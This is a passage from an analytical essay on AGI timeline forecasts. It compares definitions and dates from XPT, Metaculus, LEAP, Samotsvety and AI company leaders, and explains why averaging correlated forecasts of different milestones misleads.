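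In the table, the superforecasters' 2047 is a 25% date, so it isn't comparable with the researchers' 2047, which is a 50% date. The Metaculus row is nearly two years old, and the text of the review gives a newer figure of 2029. 80,000 Hours also says the last three groups use the same definition, which isn't quite right.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains the differences between those definitions. The XPT, or Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. They forecast the arrival of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. This definition combines conditions from both Metaculus questions but leaves out the robot. Samotsvety's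 milestone was a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts.

Hadshar's table puts the XPT results next to other forecasts, and its notes explain which milestones are harder. The XPT milestone is harder than Metaculus' weak AGI and easier than its strong version. At the end of October 2022, Metaculus members gave 2040 for the strong version, while the XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for their easier milestone. If both groups had forecast the strong version, the gap would presumably have been at least 20 years. So knowing which milestone is harder is sometimes enough to show that two groups really disagree.

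The tournament also shows how much a definition can change the same people's forecasts. The superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. In a survey afterwards, nearly all of them estimated the chance that, by 2070, there would be AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or to transform the economy just as much. Their median estimate was 13%.

Hadshar's dates also help catch a mistake in AIMultiple's list. Dilmegani reports that Samotsvety updated its forecast in January 2026 to 10% by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Hadshar dates Samotsvety's forecast to January 2023 and gives 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. All six numbers fit on one smooth curve, so they probably come from the same forecast, made three years earlier than Dilmegani reports.

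The simplest precaution is to add a row for definitions to the table comparing the dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares LEAP and the AI Futures Project with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October Benaich made nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last being "AGI 2027". In the definitions row, Lee lists the panel's 90% standard for LEAP, the automation of coding at an AI lab for the AI Futures Project, and "none" for Benaich, so readers can see at once that Benaich's date has no test attached.

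### What pooling needs

Averaging has a good reputation in forecasting because when many people estimate the same thing, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out. Metaculus' combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events.

Imagine that 100 people estimate when workers will finish restoring a cathedral, and each estimate is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 10 / √100, or one year. If the errors are correlated, with a correlation of ρ between any two people, it is:

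10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / 100)

With ρ = 0.5, this comes to 7.1 years, and asking a million people instead of 100 would barely reduce it. If they all believed the same over-optimistic architect, averaging their answers does not remove that bias.

Pooling forecasts works well only if people are forecasting the same event, make largely independent errors and don't share a strong bias. The 2047 date meets the first condition because every answer behind it was about HLMI, but the average of 2047, 2030 and 2027 doesn't, because those dates are for different events. Adamczewski's 2073 meets it if one accepts that "every task" and "every occupation" describe the same thing.

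AGI forecasters' errors are rarely independent. Metaculus members can see the current median before they answer, and some XPT teams discussed whether Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Working in teams may also have brought forecasts closer together. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, though among the AI experts it grew by 35%. Forecasts should improve if people converge because they have learned something, but if they are deferring to one another, ten similar answers contain little more information than one.

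A better reason to look at many sources together is that they can agree on a direction even when their levels can't be compared. If three bathroom scales are each wrong by a different amount but all three readings fall, the person on them has probably lost weight. For AGI, the researchers' 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys, and the Metaculus date for general AI has moved from 2057 to about 2030 since 2022. Hassabis's forecasts moved the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes him as saying "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, and by October 2026, according to Dilmegani, he expected AGI in two to three years. Because the first was an earliest date and the second an expectation, his view probably changed by more than the difference between the two figures.

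Comparing a source's forecasts over time is useful only if the question stays the same and roughly the same sort of people answer it. Metaculus has kept its question more consistent than its mix of forecasters, and company leaders are free to change their definitions. The start and end points also shouldn't be chosen to suit a conclusion, since the Metaculus date moved later during 2025 even though it is much earlier than it was in 2022.

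For their agreement to count as separate evidence, the sources must also have changed their forecasts for different reasons. If every group shortened its forecast because of ChatGPT, their agreement is one piece of evidence counted several times. ChatGPT can't explain the whole shift, because the Metaculus date for general AI had already fallen to 2040 a month before ChatGPT came out. But many of the same published results and new models have influenced every group since.

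Judging by these sources together, informed people probably expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, but the sources don't agree on a date. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an overview for general readers, warns that the forecasts predict different things and suffer from selection bias, but finds broad agreement that human-level AI is plausible within most people's lifetimes.

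### Twenty years between insiders and academics

The 2027 and 2047 dates don't conflict as they stand, though they could easily be reported as a 20-year disagreement between insiders and academics. "Could arrive by 2027" describes an early possibility, and on the researchers' averaged curve, HLMI also had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

A fairer comparison uses medians for both company leaders and surveyed experts. Legg's 50% date for minimal AGI is 2028, Hassabis's for AI with all human cognitive abilities was the end of the decade, and Amodei's remarks imply a date between 2028 and about 2030. The LEAP experts, who answered in 2026 about desk work, are a better match for these dates than the 2023 survey, which is old and covers physical work.

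| Comparison | Company leaders | Researchers or experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline dates | 2027 | 2047 | 20 years |
| Medians, with the 2023 survey | 2028 to 2030 | 2047 | 17 to 19 years |
| Medians, with LEAP | 2028 to 2030 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | 20 to 22 years |
| The same without LEAP's condition | 2028 to 2030 | About 2057 | 27 to 29 years |

A large disagreement about the pace of AI therefore remains even when the forecasts are better matched. The definitions still differ, and Legg's is easier to meet than LEAP's because it requires only what an average person can do. But Hassabis's "all human cognitive abilities" is at least as demanding as LEAP's requirement of outperforming good professionals at 90% of their desk tasks. LEAP's cost limit and its vote among panelists could explain a delay of several years, though hardly one of two decades.

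The labels "insiders" and "academics" are harder to defend, because the gap in dates is between a few prominent executives and the middle of a very divided field. More than half of LEAP's experts work in policy or economics, and those from AI companies gave much the same forecasts as the rest in 2025. Not all industry figures expect AGI soon. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that current approaches were incompatible with human-level intelligence, Live Science reported. And about 15% of the researchers who named a year for HLMI in 2023 chose 2030 or earlier, similar to the dates today's company leaders give.

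Groups have usually given closer dates when asked the same question at the same time. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for advanced AI was 2046, 14 years before the superforecasters' 2060, but only nine experts answered and the two groups' ranges overlapped for most of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in LEAP gave a date three years earlier than the experts did. Nobody has published company leaders' answers to LEAP's question, which a similar comparison would need. Todd's scoring favors the leaders, but it covers only 18 months.

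Academics and some company leaders do disagree about method. For its 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. According to Dilmegani, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Amodei's forecast depends on scaling continuing to work. Hassabis could agree with the academics and still expect AGI by 2029, if he thinks researchers will find the missing methods in time.
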